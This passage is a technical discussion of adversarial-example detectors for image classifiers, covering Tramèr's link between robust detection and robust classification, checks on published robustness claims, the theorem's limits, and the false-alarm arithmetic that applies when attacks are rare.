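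Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks, which are a poor guide to the worst case. Some had used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. One group claimed that its detector resisted adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 size of up to 8.9, but the average MNIST digit is less than that distance from an image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace the image with one of another digit.

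Robust classifiers have improved since then, but these claims still imply more robustness than the best of them have shown. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust one correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of images under attack at 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector's figures would imply 81% accuracy at 10/255, a harder test. NIC's would imply 96% at 2/255, but no model on the leaderboard exceeds 95.3% even on clean images.

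Tramèr put the best robust accuracy of classifiers trained without extra data at about 79% at 4/255. The current leader on a leaderboard that allows extra data must score between 75.3% and 93.6% at that perturbation size. The midpoint, about 84%, is a reasonable guess because accuracy fell fairly steadily in Tramèr's comparison, from 85% at 2/255 to 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. A claim that a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore still imply a notable advance in classification.

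The same check applies to new detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports 99.8% robust accuracy for its detector, RADAR, under adaptive attacks at 8/255 with 5% false alarms. After subtracting the false alarms, this implies a classifier that is right about 95% of the time at 4/255, before allowing for its ordinary mistakes. The result deserves as much scrutiny as such a classifier would get, especially since the same attacks reduced two rival detectors to 0%.

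Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results are easier to believe. On CIFAR-10, subtracting missed attacks (57.2%), false alarms (5.6%) and ordinary mistakes (7.0%) from 100% leaves an accuracy of about 30%, which current classifiers easily exceed at a perturbation size of 4/255.

Tramèr asks designers to report robust accuracy with detection directly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a similar figure, the share of correctly classified images for which an attack either fails to mislead the classifier or is caught by the detector. This figure does not include false alarms on clean images, which still have to be subtracted.

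### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem links robust detection to robust classification, but it does not prove that either is impossible or that a particular detector fails. It shows that a strong claim about a detector implies an equally strong claim about a classifier. A much more robust classifier might therefore lead to a more robust detector.

The classifier h is also far too slow to use. To search every image within 4 brightness steps of a CIFAR-10 input, it might have to check nine values for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, or about 10^2931 images. A real detector could therefore be robust even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that runs in a reasonable time.

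Tramèr accepts this but doubts that computing time is what keeps classifiers from being robust. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is achieving the same on new images. His construction needs no extra training data, so a good detector would solve that problem too.

Proven results for practical systems also fit the pattern. One classifier is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector achieves 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier's figure drops to 33% and the detector's to 32%.

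The theorem applies only to attacks within a given distance of an original image. The malicious decoder's average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 is 4.80, which exceeds 4.0, the largest L2 distance in Tramèr's survey of CIFAR-10 detectors. Its average change per value is also well above the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. A detector that caught every image from such a decoder would therefore not imply anything about classifiers' robustness at 4/255, and a detector that is robust at 8/255 might miss all of these images.

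Unrestricted adversarial examples may have no original to measure a distance from. Adversarial patches, which replace one area of a picture, do have an original, but the proof doesn't cover them if distance is measured only by patch size, because it depends on the triangle inequality. Adding a small patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner makes two small changes, but a single patch covering both would have to cover almost the whole picture, so the inequality fails.

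The theorem also assumes that a detector judges each input separately, so it doesn't cover batch tests or stateful detectors. These have had mixed results against adaptive attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested two stateful detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, against OARS, a strategy that adjusts the attacker's queries to avoid matches. Every attack that used OARS got past both detectors, with success rates of 37% to 100%. Two other detectors did better in tests by their own designers. AdvQDet's own detector reduced the success rate to 0%, detecting the attacks within three queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* reports that OARS can beat its detector only by adding a lot of noise.

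Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim to prove in *Provable Adversarial Detection* that detection can succeed. They round each pixel value up or down to a prime number of hundredths, depending on a secret bit, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. They then check whether an image has similar neighbours in the rounded version and in the classifier's features, on the theory that an attack disturbs the two differently.

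The proof relies on assumptions about the gaps between primes and how much the features vary. With the finer rounding, the method can round away changes of at most 0.0018, less than half a brightness step, so most attacks also change the rounded image. If the guarantee covered every change up to 8/255, Tramèr's construction would turn it into a guarantee for a classifier against changes up to 4/255.

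### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that no attacker can deliberately evade may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, so that a million inputs include 100 adversarial ones and 999,900 clean ones. The table shows what happens if the detector catches 95% of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
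|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, which many papers use, an operator would investigate more than 500 alarms for each real attack. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but even then fewer than one alarm in 100 would be a real attack.

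A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 38.8% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 21.5% at a 1% rate. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, the stricter setting would catch about 22 of them and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag one of them on average. Even if it flagged none, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or about 300 false alarms per million clean inputs.

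A detector's alarms are more reliable when attacks are common. If a malicious decoder makes 95% of inputs adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, about 99.7% of its alarms are correct. An outside attacker is more likely to send a few adversarial images among many harmless ones, and can try again after a rejection. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one image through.

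How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking 50,000 people in a million to take another photograph may be tolerable, but having staff examine 50,000 images to find 95 attacks probably isn't.
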